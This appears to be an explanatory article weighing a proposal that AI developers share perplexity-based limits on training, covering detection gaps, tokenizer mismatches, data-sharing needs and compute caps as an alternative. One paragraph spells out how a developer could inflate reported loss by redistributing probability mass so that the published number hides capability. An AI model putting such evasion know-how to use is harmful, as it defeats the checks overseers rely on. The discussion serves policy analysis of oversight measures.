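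The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that Pachocki did not give a first limit or a date, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea.

Perplexity is useful as an alarm because a developer can measure it at every checkpoint with little compute and forecast it better than almost any test score. The developer could therefore see a limit approaching and stop training in time. Perplexity also lacks the kind of ceiling that made METR's older tasks uninformative, although it will fall more slowly as models approach its unknown minimum. And a developer can set a perplexity limit without guessing which abilities will appear beyond it.

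The biggest objection is that perplexity misses whatever a model learns after pretraining. Because OpenAI's loss barely moved for almost three years after GPT-4, a limit set slightly below GPT-4's value would have allowed the entire development of reasoning models. Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" leaves room to fix this, but much of the detection would then depend on those measurements.

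One limit is also hard to apply to several developers. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. A limit on the loss per token would therefore stop Anthropic's models sooner, even if they predicted the text no better. OpenAI staff replied that they weren't proposing a specific rule and that adjusting for this difference wouldn't be hard. Measuring the loss per byte would correct for it, but companies would still need a shared text that none of them had trained on.

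They would need each other's figures too. Microsoft has published one, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should follow, starting with how its own models compare with each other. He adds that US securities law may make this difficult before 14 December, when the quiet period after the company's stock-market launch ends.

A developer could also cheat by raising the model's perplexity. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that this would be easy to do with almost no loss of useful ability. For example, a developer could take 10% of the probability from each of the model's predictions and spread it evenly over all tokens. The right token would usually become 10% less probable, which raises the loss by about 0.105. A loss of 0.68 would become about 0.785, while the model's first choice for every token stayed the same. An inspector would need access to the model to find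 this, because the published number alone would not reveal it. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage is easy, but thinks that most other plausible measures would be even easier to game.

Stein-Perlman also doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to resume after reaching a limit. He would rather cap the compute that companies use, because a limit on finished models lets research continue. Suppose a company stops at the limit for a year while its researchers keep improving their methods on small models, and training efficiency doubles every six months. When the limit lifts, the company's first large run on the same chips will be equivalent to using four times the compute. Anthropic once required a new round of tests after an increase of that size.
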